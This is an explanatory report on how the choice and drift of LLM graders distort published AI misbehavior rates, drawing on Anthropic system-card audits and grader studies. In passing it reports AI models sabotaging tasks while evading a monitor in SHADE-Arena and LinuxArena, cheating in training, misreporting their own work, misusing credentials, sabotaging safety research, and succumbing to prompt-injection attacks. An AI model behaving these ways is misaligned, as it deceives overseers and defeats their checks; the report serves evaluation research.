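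Detecting a Claude grader's preference for familiar text requires a second grader from another model family. Both graders would score the same transcripts, some by Claude and some by other models. If the Claude grader is only more lenient, its scores will differ from the other grader's by about the same amount on both groups. A larger gap on Claude's transcripts would suggest either that the Claude grader favors its own family or that the other grader is biased against Claude. Human labels could help distinguish the two.

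### Effects on a ranking and on a trend

Own-family preference can distort a comparison between developers. In a hypothetical case, developer A's model misbehaves in 5% of transcripts and developer B's model in 4%. Each developer's grader has a specificity of 0.99 on both models, but its sensitivity is 0.90 on the rival's model and only 0.70 on its own developer's model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
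| True rate | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Measured by A's grader | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Measured by B's grader | 5.5% | 3.8% |

A's grader scores the worse model slightly ahead. B's grader ranks the models correctly but widens the gap between them from 1 point to 1.7. Both developers could publish their figures in good faith, and each would have reason to think its own model compared well.

Leniency toward clean transcripts could matter more when misbehavior is rare. If the true rate is 1% and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90, raising its specificity from 0.990 to 0.995 for models of its own family would lower their measured rate from 1.9% to 1.4%, although they behave no better. The overestimation ratio would not show this, because it counts only failures that a grader excuses, not false alarms.

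A ranking of models can be accurate even when each developer's own model does the grading. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow their developers' published behavior guidelines, with each developer's own model as the grader. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Averaging the verdicts of three graders, one from each company, changed the scores little. This suggests that graders favoring their own family was not the main reason for the order, although each developer's own model still supplied a third of its average. It would also take a much larger grading error to reverse the order of Anthropic and Google, which were about 0.18 apart, than that of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were less than 0.06 apart.

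In a single developer's trend, every target model belongs to the same family, so a constant grader preference does limited harm. If the grader always has a sensitivity of 0.70 on the family, the measured rates are too low but still rise and fall with the true rate. A preference that grows or shrinks between releases does more harm. In the next hypothetical example, a developer grades each release with its newest model, and each new grader is more lenient toward the family than the last, while specificity stays at 0.99.

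| Release | True rate | Grader's sensitivity on its own family | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.90 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.80 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.70 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.60 | 4.0% |

The measured rate falls by more than a quarter while the models' behavior stays the same. It is uncertain whether real graders become more lenient in this way. Roytburg and colleagues found more self-preference in larger models, and Yang, Hu and colleagues found that more capable models were often more biased. In the medical study, however, the size of a model's bias didn't follow the quality of its answers, and in Anthropic's label test the bias didn't increase steadily from one Claude model to the next.

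Using an old grader from the same family could produce the opposite error. If each new release writes less like the grader, the grader may gradually favor the releases less and catch more of their misbehavior, so the measured rate would rise even if the true rate stayed constant. A developer that replaces an outside grader with one of its own models may see a single sudden drop in the measured rate, which would be easy to mistake for an improvement in the next release.

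## Which model graded which release in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic's broadest check on how a new model behaves is the *automated behavioral audit*, in which one language model stages conversations with the target model and another scores them. Anthropic included the audit in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and had repeated it for at least nine more models by November 2026. Both the grader and the test changed over that period, which makes it harder to read the published scores as a trend.

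### How the audit produces a score

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. They include attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave on its own, and routine work with simulated users. An auditor model, which Anthropic calls the investigator, acts out each scenario by playing the user and simulating tools, as the auditor model in Bloom does. It can also insert turns that the target never wrote, or rewind and try again, so a single session may contain dozens of conversations. In some sessions, the target uses real tools on an isolated computer, through either a desktop or a coding program such as Claude Code. Two auditor models each worked through the conversation scenarios, producing about 4,100 sessions per target model.

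The grader then scores every session on every dimension of the rubric, whatever the session was about. For example, a conversation about personal finances gets scores for harmful sexual content and political propaganda. The grader skips a dimension only if it could not possibly apply, such as one about inserted turns when the auditor model inserted none. The published figure for each dimension is the average score across all sessions, out of a maximum of 10.

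The absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios, as Petri's published averages do. Anthropic describes the scores as "valuable primarily for comparing models."

### Three sets of graders in five months

The table lists the models used in three of Anthropic's measurements from 2026. Two are runs of the internal audit, one for the Claude Opus 4.8 card and one for the Mythos 5.1 card. The third is a run of Petri for the Claude Mythos Preview card. According to *Petri*, a page of outside notes on that card, Petri is a smaller, public audit in the same style as the internal one, and it works with any developer's models.

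| Measurement | Date | Auditor models | Graders | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Petri | April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 362 scenarios |
| Opus 4.8, internal audit | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, helpful-only Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview, helpful-only Opus 4.7 | About 2,600 investigations |
| Mythos 5.1, internal audit | September 2026 | Mythos 5, helpful-only Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 | About 4,100 sessions from 2,100 scenarios |

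A helpful-only model is a version without the usual safeguards, so it is presumably more likely to play a fraudster or a bomb-maker. The figure of 362 scenarios may be a count of transcripts, since Petri 2.0's standard run gives 181 scenarios to each of two auditor models.

No grader appears in more than one row. Anthropic also went from two graders to one between the Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1 cards. Averaging a strict grader's scores with a lenient grader's partly offsets both tendencies, but with a single grader there is nothing to offset them. The Petri run averages scores from graders made by three developers, so its results are probably the least affected by any preference for Claude. They are on a different scale from the internal audit's scores, though, because the scenarios and graders are different.

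In the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Mythos 5 was an auditor model, the only grader in the audit, and one of three older models tested for comparison; the other two were Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic also had it check a draft of the alignment chapter against the company's internal discussions. In its review, Mythos 5 described the draft as accurate but wrote that its list of the audit's blind spots omitted some known gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors.

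Mythos 5 graded its own transcripts, and if it scored them too favorably, as many graders did in the studies of self-preference, the audit would understate how much Mythos 5.1 had improved on it. Anthropic found an improvement anyway, so that result is fairly safe from this objection. The comparison between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 is more vulnerable to grader bias. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior, and that gap could shrink or grow if one model's writing was slightly more familiar to the grader. Mythos 5 showed no clear bias in Anthropic's self-recognition test, but that test covers only reactions to an author's name.

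### Comparisons within a card and lines across cards

In the Mythos 5.1 card, the same grader scored all four target models on the same scenarios. If it was too strict with all of them by the same amount, the differences between their scores are still correct. This isn't guaranteed for scores from two different cards.

For example, suppose a developer tests model X in two successive cards. In the first card, X averages 2.0 for misaligned behavior and a new model, Y, averages 1.8. For the second card, the developer switches to a grader that scores everything 0.5 points higher, and X averages 2.5 while a newer model, Z, averages 2.1. A chart of each card's new model would show misbehavior rising from 1.8 to 2.1, even though Z is the best behaved of the three. Z scored 0.4 points lower than X on the same grader, while Y scored only 0.2 points lower. Readers can detect the error only because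 the developer tested X twice, and the correction assumes that the new grader shifted every model's score equally.

The error bars on a chart would not reflect differences between graders. Anthropic gives 95% confidence intervals for the audit's averages. If scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across 4,100 independent sessions, the interval would extend about 0.05 points either side of the average. A grader that was 0.2 points stricter would shift the average by four times that amount without widening the interval. Grading more sessions would give a more precise estimate of that grader's average score but would not reduce the grader's own error.

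Anthropic charts the audit's scores and describes the main differences in words, which readers can follow from card to card. Anthropic found Mythos 5's behavior in tests roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In July 2026, it called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit and reported that Opus 5 surpassed Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on various measures. In the September card, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 slightly behind Opus 5 but ahead of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

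Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 appear in both the July and September cards, and Opus 5 ranks ahead of the other two both times, so that part of the ranking held despite whatever Anthropic changed in between. The descriptions are too coarse to show whether the gaps widened or narrowed. They also compare Mythos 5.1 with Opus 4.8 only indirectly, through Mythos 5. Since Mythos 5 was only "roughly" level with Opus 4.8, and on a different version of the tests, it is plausible but not established that Mythos 5.1 behaves better than Opus 4.8.

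Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best audit scores of any model so far. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) describes a narrower claim, that Anthropic reports better results than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in an audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios. A comparison with a few recent models needs only one round of testing with one grader. To show that Opus 5.5 beats every earlier model, Anthropic would have to run all of them through the current audit or treat scores from several versions of the audit as comparable. A week later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) made a more limited claim, that the model matched or improved on Sonnet 5 on most measures of alignment.

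### What else changed besides the grader

The scores would not form a simple series even if Anthropic had kept the same grader throughout, because the number of scenarios also changed. The internal audit of Mythos Preview used about 1,150 scenarios and 2,300 sessions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another page of the outside notes. By September, the number of scenarios had nearly doubled.

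The size of the set affects average scores because the grader scores every session on every dimension. Suppose that 50 scenarios give a target model an opportunity to commit fraud, and that it averages 5 on those and gets the minimum score, 1, on all others. In a set of 1,150 scenarios, its average for fraud is 1.17. If the developer adds 950 scenarios that have nothing to do with fraud, the average falls to 1.10. The part of the average above the minimum shrinks by almost half, although the model behaves as before. Adding scenarios that invite fraud would raise the average instead.

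Anthropic has added scenarios aimed at particular problems. For Mythos 5.1, it wrote scenarios to test whether a model tries to break out of its sandbox, the isolated computer it works on, when a task is otherwise impossible. For Opus 5.5, it broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, more impossible tasks and situations modeled on real incidents. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the audit chapter of the Mythos 5.2 card includes a test of whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, where programmers download shared code. These additions make the audit more useful for finding dangerous behavior, but they also mean that a higher average for misaligned behavior could come from harder scenarios.

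The session format has also changed. Anthropic described its sessions with a graphical desktop as a pilot in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, but in September they were part of the main audit.

The rubric has also grown. The outside notes on Mythos Preview mention roughly 30 dimensions, while the Mythos 5.1 card defines 60, from fraud and sycophancy to warmth and creative skill. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that Petri's grader matched human labels for evaluation awareness better when it scored one dimension per call instead of all of them at once. If Anthropic's grader scores all its dimensions together, a longer rubric could change its deception scores even if the definition of deception stayed the same.

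Some of the scenarios may favor newer models. Anthropic seeds part of the audit with real internal sessions in which an earlier model did something destructive or reckless, and asks the auditor model to explore how they might continue. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog about a different search for failures, Anthropic warns that its scenarios often contain details tailored to the models it was testing at the time. A newer model may then show a lower rate of misbehavior partly because nobody has found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. Using the same grader for old and new models does not solve this, because the bias comes from the conversations being graded.

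Two averages from the same card are not always comparable. Anthropic ran a second audit of the Mythos 5.1 model with its deployed safeguards, including those of Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use. Some of Fable 5.1's safeguards pass sensitive requests to an older model. This audit used about 720 scenarios, all conversations with simulated tools. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its safeguards behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Comparing Fable 5.1's average from this audit with Mythos 5.1's average from the main one would mix the effect of the safeguards with the effect of a different set of scenarios.

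The Mythos 5.1 card also shows how much changing one component of a test can affect the results. The test covers *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker and later trained a stronger version, and Anthropic published results for both on the same 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the target models used extended thinking and Anthropic's extra detection layer was off.

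| Target model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 goes from second best to worst. The rates for the two Fable models are hard to attribute to a single model, because safeguards passed many of their requests to Opus 4.8. Publishing both sets of results is still useful, because Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on. A reader who had only the old figure for Opus 5 and a new figure for its successor could wrongly conclude that the successor was much weaker, when the difference came from the better attacker.

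The same chapter corrects an error in earlier cards. Gray Swan had labeled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" although a changed default setting had left thinking on. The corrected "without thinking" results for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 therefore describe a different condition from the earlier results with the same label.

### When the grader is also the opponent

In most of these tests, the grader reads a transcript after the conversation ends and has no effect on whether the target model misbehaved. But in SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, the grader is a monitor whose score helps determine whether the target succeeds. The target receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, with instructions to complete both without arousing the monitor's suspicion. It succeeds if it completes the side task and the monitor's suspicion score stays below a threshold.

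For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic replaced the monitor with Opus 4.8 and gave it the prompt Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal traffic. A monitor that catches more lowers every target model's success rate. At the same time, Anthropic began using an automated search for instructions that make the target models stealthier, which raises the success rate. A difference in success rate from an earlier card could therefore come from the monitor, the search, or the new model.

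Anthropic dealt with this by retesting every model against the new monitor with each of the new instructions, and it reported each model's most successful run. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Mythos 5.1 went undetected in 16% to 17% of attempts, about the same as Mythos Preview and more than any other model. When its reasoning was hidden, it went undetected in about 25% of attempts, slightly less than Mythos Preview.

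Anthropic made the same changes to its version of LinuxArena, a similar test on real Linux machines. Earlier cards gave results for two monitors, one that reasoned before its verdict and one that did not, and Anthropic now uses only the one that reasons. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in about 13% of attempts with extended thinking and 22% without, more than any earlier Claude model. The new instructions made nearly every target stealthier, with the largest gain for Mythos 5.1 and the smallest for Opus 4.8, while Sonnet 5 stayed near zero. The upgrade therefore changed the gaps between models as well as the overall level, so subtracting a constant from the new scores would not recover the old ones.

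### One grader for every model since Opus 4.6

The Mythos 5.1 card also contains a comparison across releases that uses the same grader throughout, Opus 4.8. It covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic used automated classifiers to look for cheating and lying in training episodes from Mythos 5.1 and every model released since Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 came out about three months after Opus 4.6, so Anthropic must have gone back and scored the older model's episodes or generated new ones.

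One classifier flags episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what the model did. On training environments that the earliest models in the comparison also used, it flagged 0.59% of episodes from Opus 4.6 and 0.46% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates for later models were between 0.16% and 0.30%, and the rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.18%.

This is better evidence of a real decline than a trend across several audits. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, and it flagged only 0.16% of one model's episodes, so its false-alarm rate can hardly be much higher than that. The measured rate of lying fell to less than a third of its starting value. If the classifier made errors at the same rate on every model, the true rate fell by at least as large a factor, because any false alarms would add the same amount to both figures and make the decline look smaller than it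 was.

The assumption of constant errors could still be wrong, because the same grader can become less sensitive when the behavior changes. If newer models mislead people in less obvious ways, a classifier that flags only blatant contradictions would miss more cases, and the measured rate would fall more than the true rate. Only human labels on episodes from both old and new models could settle whether the errors are constant.

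The environments are a larger problem, because Anthropic trained each model on a different mix of tasks. The card includes rates for both the full mix and the shared environments. Opus 4.6's rate of false reports was 0.59% in the shared environments but about 0.45% across its full mix. The model and the grader were the same, so the choice of tasks alone lowered the rate by about a quarter. Across the full mixes, rates fell from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic considers these rates less directly comparable than those from the shared environments.

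The effect is even stronger for credential misuse, where a model uses or looks for passwords and keys that it should not have. In a fixed set of older environments, every model's rate was below 0.01%, and the classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1. Across Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which includes newer environments, the rate was 0.43%. A reader could cite the results from the older environments as evidence that the problem has disappeared, or the rate across the full mix as evidence that it is more common than lying.

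The measured rate of cheating depends heavily on whether unrewarded attempts count. The grader looked for episodes in which the model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and judged whether the attempt earned a reward. On a large group of coding environments, the rate of rewarded cheating was between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. Attempts were far more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model on the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate by both measures. But the rate of rewarded cheating partly reflects how well the environments prevent it, so a developer that fixes exploitable environments between releases will see the rate fall even if its models try just as often.

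Anthropic held both the grader and the tasks constant in a smaller comparison of *grader awareness*, meaning that a model's written output refers to a grader or reward that the prompt never mentioned. Anthropic had Opus 5 attempt tasks from 16 coding environments and compared the results with Mythos 5.1's training transcripts on the same tasks. The two models had similar rates of grader awareness. This design rules out more explanations than any of the others, but it covers only two models, and Anthropic chose the environments because grader awareness was already common there. It also compares a finished model with one that was still in training.

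### What developers disclose about their graders

To interpret a change in a misbehavior rate, readers need to know which model did the grading and how often it was wrong. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card names the audit's grader and auditor models but does not report the grader's sensitivity, specificity or rate of agreement with human raters. Anthropic staff did read hundreds of transcripts for the alignment assessment as a whole. OpenAI estimated the precision and recall of its 2025 deception monitor but did not name the model behind the published rate.

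Readers who know only the graders' names can see that two cards used different graders, but not how far the change could have moved the scores. Error rates without names allow a rough correction, but only while the grader stays the same, which outsiders can't check. Both companies partly address this by testing older models alongside the new one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Outsiders also have trouble repeating the measurements. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes a Norwegian research institute's review, which compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The review found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because those results depended on internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets or settings that the public interface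 does not offer. Similarly, nobody without access to a helpful-only Claude model can repeat the behavioral audit sessions that such a model staged. The Petri run for Mythos Preview is easier to check because the tool and the scenarios are public.

Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about comparisons with competitors and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training. However, Anthropic had stopped publishing some contamination details that earlier cards included, and such omissions can make a series of cards harder to compare even if every test stays the same.

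Simula's sharpest criticism in the review is that Anthropic reported an important detail quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The UK's AI safety institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and Anthropic included this in the card. The finding is compatible with Anthropic's summary that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, because a large change in one behavior may barely move a broad average. Suppose that 1% of an audit's scenarios involve safety research, that the model sabotages the work in 35% of those scenarios, up from 5%, and that each case adds 8 points to the session's score. The overall average would rise by 0.024 points, about half the margin of error in the earlier example with 4,100 sessions.

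## Keeping the same grader for years

A developer could keep its scores comparable from one system card to the next by choosing a grader and never replacing it. With such a *frozen grader*, no grader upgrade can change the measured rate, and old scores need no conversion. But keeping the same grader is harder than it sounds, and the grader may not stay equally accurate.

### What has to stay frozen

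Keeping a grader the same means freezing its weights, prompt, rubric and sampling settings, but the provider of a commercial model can stop users from controlling the sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of October 21, 2026 no longer accepts temperature or two related settings that control randomness. A grading script that sets the temperature to zero will fail under that version, even if the grader is still available.

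Fixing a commercial grader's version and temperature doesn't make its verdicts fully repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four graders compare chatbot answers ten times each at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, verdicts flipped between runs at a rate of 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini, the flips largely averaged out, and the same models ranked highest in all ten runs.

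Parsing failures can distort the results more. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the parser could not read about 24% of Gemini's verdicts, and the later experiments forced graders to answer in a fixed format. A team that made the same change halfway through a series would start counting many transcripts it had previously dropped.

The software and hardware that run the model are the hardest part of a grader to keep unchanged. Graphics processors round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware and with the other requests in progress. When two verdicts are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the grader gives. *Aynaz* (2026) describes a grader that scored the same 131 answers twice in one day, with the same model and prompt. The servers moved from two processors to one between the runs,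 and 24 verdicts changed. Three runs before the move had agreed on all 120 cases they had in common.

These changes can also lean in one direction. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to judge the same 279 cases through two hosting arrangements, with an identical prompt and no randomness. The verdicts differed on 22% of the cases. On cases with conflicting evidence, the grader wrongly took a side 48% of the time on one host and 39% on the other.

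One possible cause is quantization, in which a host stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns that fixing the model's version is not enough to keep the grader the same if a routing service chooses the host. It recommends also fixing the host and recording it for every call.

A team can get exactly repeatable outputs from a model on its own server. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) ran Gemma 4 31B on software with a feature that keeps calculations from depending on how many requests arrive together. All 700 outputs over two days were identical byte for byte. With that feature off and eight programs sending requests at once, the output varied on 58 of 70 prompts, and the final label varied on 5. The feature made the run 18% longer and did not work with Qwen3.8 27B.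 A team that wants to repeat its grading years later should therefore store the serving software along with the weights.

### How long a commercial grader lasts

Anyone can download an open-weight grader and keep it indefinitely. A dated version of a commercial model also has fixed weights, at least in principle, but only the provider can run it, and providers retire old models.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but notice for previews can be as short as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten these periods. The table shows how long some of the graders from the studies and tools described earlier were, or will have been, available to outsiders.

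| Grader | Example of its use | Version date | End of access | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Petri tutorial | May 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Bloom's benchmarks | August 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 mini | Regrading of fine-tuned Llama models | August 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 mini | EMERGE benchmark | April 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
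| GPT-4o, older of two remaining versions | Emergent-misalignment protocol | August 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |

Less than a year after Bloom's benchmarks were published, nobody outside Anthropic can rerun them with their original grader. Research on emergent misalignment is about to lose its standard grader, GPT-4o, too. OpenAI's notice is dated October 14, 2026, only three months before the shutdown. OpenAI is also closing its hosted service for running evaluations and graders, so teams that kept their grading setup there have to move it. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini version, but the older version disappeared from the cloud platform during the study.

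Some users may keep access to a model after it is retired. OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when it retires them. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again at some point. Until then, Anthropic could keep grading with a retired Claude model, but outsiders could not check the results.

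An open-weight grader avoids these problems, though the team has to run it and can choose only among models whose developers release the weights. Storing the transcripts matters just as much, because developers retire target models as well as graders, and a team that has lost both a model and its transcripts cannot measure that release again.

### Drift without any change to the grader

A grader's sensitivity and specificity depend on the transcripts it grades, and each new model release produces different transcripts. The measured rate of misbehavior can therefore drift away from the true rate even if the grader never changes.

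Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term *judge drift* for when an unchanged grader agrees less with people because the conversations it reads have changed. They tested it on customers' conversations with shopping chatbots. People had rated these conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The graders, GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed version of Gemma 4, each read a sequence of 500 turns, and a program revised their prompts at six fixed points. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores in the sequence.

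The graders were not revised between turns 163 and 265, so their errors just before and just after the change show how it affects a frozen grader. In sequences where low scores came first, one version of the GPT-5.4-nano grader was off by a median of 0.38 points before the change and 0.67 points after it. The worst Gemma grader's error rose from 0.34 to 1.04. Those two graders used prompts tuned to the earlier conversations, and prompts tuned by other methods held up better. The original, untuned prompt became more accurate. The published figures imply that its error with GPT-5.4-nano fell from roughly 0.8 points to roughly 0.6.

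Revising the prompts again eventually reduced the errors, though most graders did not fully regain their earlier advantage over the original prompt. Revisions triggered by recent errors worked better than a fixed schedule in most of the settings tested. But for a series of misbehavior rates, a revised prompt is a new grader, so revising it brings back the problem that freezing was supposed to solve. The experiment also relied on immediate and complete human feedback. The researchers created the change by reselecting conversations from one dataset, so the experiment does not show how much drift a new target model would cause.

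An anchor set would miss this kind of drift because, as *Who Drifted* (2026) points out, the old transcripts in the set do not change when the system under test does.

### The shelf life of trained graders

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on newer target models. The study concerns correct and incorrect answers, not misbehavior. Its main dataset, DeepScaleR, has 40,000 competition-level math problems with known solutions.

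The team sorted the models that answered the problems into two groups. The weaker and mostly older group, which included Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, got between 17% and 26% of answers right. The stronger and mostly newer group, which included Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 32B, got between 42% and 50%. A grader saw two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. It saw each pair in both orders and earned credit only if it picked correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

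The graders started from three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. The team trained each with three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the grader learns to imitate explanations by GPT-4o that reached the right verdict. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the grader learns to prefer the explanation with the right verdict in each pair. The third method combines SFT and DPO. No grader learned from its own base model's answers, which kept self-preference out of the experiment. The table gives accuracy in percent on problems the graders had not seen in training.

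| Base model and recipe | Trained on weaker models, tested on weaker | Trained on weaker, tested on stronger | Trained on stronger, tested on weaker | Trained on stronger, tested on stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
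| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Every grader trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 points. The graders trained on the stronger models' answers generalized better. On the weaker models' answers, they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the graders trained on those answers.

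Outdated training is not the whole explanation, because even before this training the three base models did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the stronger models' answers. Perhaps a strong model's wrong solutions look more convincing. The base models' result may matter more for misbehavior rates than the main one, because tools such as Bloom and Petri prompt general models instead of using specially trained graders. However, the base models were weak graders, with accuracies between 28% and 41%.

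The losses also depend on the subject. When the team repeated the experiment with Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 fields, the graders trained on weaker models lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on the stronger models' answers. New questions often reduced accuracy more than new models did. On the math problems, one Mistral grader was 81.3% accurate on fresh answers to questions from its training set and 71.1% accurate on new questions. If misbehavior graders behave similarly, adding scenarios to an audit could change a trained grader's accuracy even if the target model stayed the same.

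Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, in which a grader trained on weaker models gets a further round of training on stronger ones. They tested this only with DPO and only on mathematics. The gap between accuracy on the weaker and stronger models' answers shrank for all three base models, from 5.5 to 2.9 points for Llama and from 3.2 to 0.8 for Mistral Small. Part of this narrowing, which they describe as a more balanced adaptation, came from lower accuracy on the weaker models' answers. Ministral's accuracy on the stronger models' answers did not improve. For each base model, training from scratch on the stronger models still gave about 4 points higher accuracy on their answers. Continual training also changes the weights, so the grader is no longer frozen.

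### Whether a fixed grader's errors cancel

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues for using a fixed misbehavior grader. Kaplan says the grader does not have to be perfect or more capable than the model to detect a change in it. If its blind spots and biases are the same before and after the change, they cancel in the comparison.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Llama 3.3 70B then classified the models' replies to 180 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would accept resources its task did not require. Llama 3.1 8B gave an acceptable reply 31 percentage points less often after training on harmful advice than after training on correct advice. When the same model answered the same questions twice, the results differed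 by only 0.6 points on average across 40 configurations.

That repeat test shows that the measurement is stable, but not that the errors cancel when the model changes. Two samples from one model contain the same kinds of replies, so the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. Kaplan accepts that a change entirely within the grader's blind spots would go undetected. The grader would detect a change partly within them, but understate it. In a separate check, the grader identified only 77% of medical answers known to be harmful. Even if that figure never changed, every difference between two models would look about a quarter smaller than it was. If a later model gave subtler bad advice, the figure would probably fall.

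Freezing the grader also doesn't keep results comparable if the target model's settings change. One of Kaplan's models, a Qwen3.5 9B trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful, seemed unaffected when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, the same model gave acceptable replies 30 percentage points less often than the version trained on correct advice.

Scores on a fixed scale can also reach the maximum, leaving little room to measure improvement. A second grader in the study scored replies from 1 to 7, and 97% of the replies from Qwen trained on correct advice, with reasoning on, scored 7, so a better model could not have scored much higher. False alarms similarly put a floor under measured misbehavior rates, so a grader that was precise enough for early releases may be too crude for better-behaved ones.

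No known study runs one fixed misbehavior grader on several generations of models and checks its verdicts against human labels for each generation. Kaplan's experiments come closest, but they compare versions of two small models and do not measure how the grader's error rates differ between versions. It is therefore unknown whether a fixed grader loses accuracy over time, or how quickly.

### Old grader or new grader

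If newer models misbehave more subtly, an old grader can show an improvement that did not happen. Suppose that two releases both misbehave in 5% of transcripts. In the first, 3% of transcripts contain blatant misbehavior and 2% contain subtle misbehavior. In the second, the shares are 1% and 4%. The old grader catches 90% of the blatant cases but only 30% of the subtle ones. A new grader catches 90% of the blatant cases and 80% of the subtle ones. Both graders wrongly flag 1% of the transcripts that contain no misbehavior.

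| | True rate | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1 | 5% | 4.25% | 5.25% |
| Release 2 | 5% | 3.05% | 5.05% |

A developer that keeps the old grader reports that misbehavior fell by more than a quarter. If it uses the new grader only for the second release, it reports a rise from 4.25% to 5.05%. Grading both releases with the new grader gives 5.25% and 5.05%, which is close to the truth. The extra percentage point for Release 1 is misbehavior that the old grader missed. Regrading the first release requires its transcripts and changes the record of a model that may no longer be in use.

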